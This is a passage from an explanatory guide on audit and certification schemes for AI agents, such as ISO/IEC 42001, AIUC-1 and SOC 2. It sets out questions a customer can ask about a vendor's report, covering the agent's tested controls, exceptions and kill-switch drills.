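| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | An outside certification body | A full audit every three years, with yearly checks between |
| AIUC-1 | One agent's code, settings, logs and behaviour under attack | An accredited auditor and AIUC | Behaviour every quarter |
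| Agreed-upon procedures | Whatever the parties agree, such as the error rate on 200 refunds | An accounting firm | When the company orders it |
| AICPA and AIUC offering | SOC 2 controls together with AIUC-1 | An accounting firm for SOC 2; AIUC-1 also involves AIUC | In a pilot, with full launch expected in early 2027 |

Most public descriptions of these services come from organisations that profit from them. Schellman and Sensiba sell the audits. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for audit firms, called AIUC-1 "the world's reference standard" in a press release announcing its own certificate. The accounting profession has an interest too. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* covers a report in which the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart conclude that accountants are ideally placed to provide such services. Journal of Accountancy's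 *A new frontier* makes a similar case but gives a better reason, which is that AI developers rarely let outsiders examine their software. An auditor bound by confidentiality might get access that a customer can't.

For a customer worried about the support agent, AIUC-1 and agreed-upon procedures would add the most, because both involve examining what the agent does. The customer should ask which version of the agent the testers examined. A quarterly test in January gives limited comfort about an agent that got a new model and a new tool in February.

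### Questions to put to a report

Mondaq advises customers to match their effort to the risk a vendor presents. A shop whose support tickets contain little beyond names and order numbers can probably stop after a few questions, while a hospital should read the whole report and follow up in writing. Both should first check the audit firm. The Journal of Accountancy suggests that companies hiring an auditor look at the firm's size, experience and peer review results, and ask how it samples and stays independent. A customer can put the same questions to the vendor.

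The following questions concern the agent.

1. **Is the agent in the system description?** Look for the agent, its tools, the data it can read and the model provider. A phrase such as "support tooling" isn't enough. The customer should then ask the vendor in writing whether an AI agent can read or change its data, and since when. If the vendor introduced the agent after the audit period ended, the report contains no test of it.

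2. **Which of its controls did the auditor test, and how?** The list of tests should include the agent's credential, its permissions, changes to its model and prompt, and the alerts on its actions. For each one, check whether the auditor inspected records or tried the control, or only asked somebody about it. Look also for limits on the total as well as on each action.

3. **Were there exceptions?** Look in the test results, even if the opinion is clean, and read management's responses. An access review that took place a week late matters much less than a refund that went through after the agent was supposed to have stopped. A report with no exceptions at all may reflect a well-run company, but Mondaq suggests some curiosity when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents. The customer can ask the vendor for an example of a problem that its own staff found and fixed during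 the period.

4. **Did anyone exercise the kill switch?** If the result is "control did not operate", the auditor has no evidence that the switch works. Ask for the date of the last drill, the time between pressing the switch and the agent's last successful action, and whether old tokens and queued jobs also stopped. If a vendor knows only that the switch exists, the customer should assume that the agent could keep acting for as long as its tokens last.
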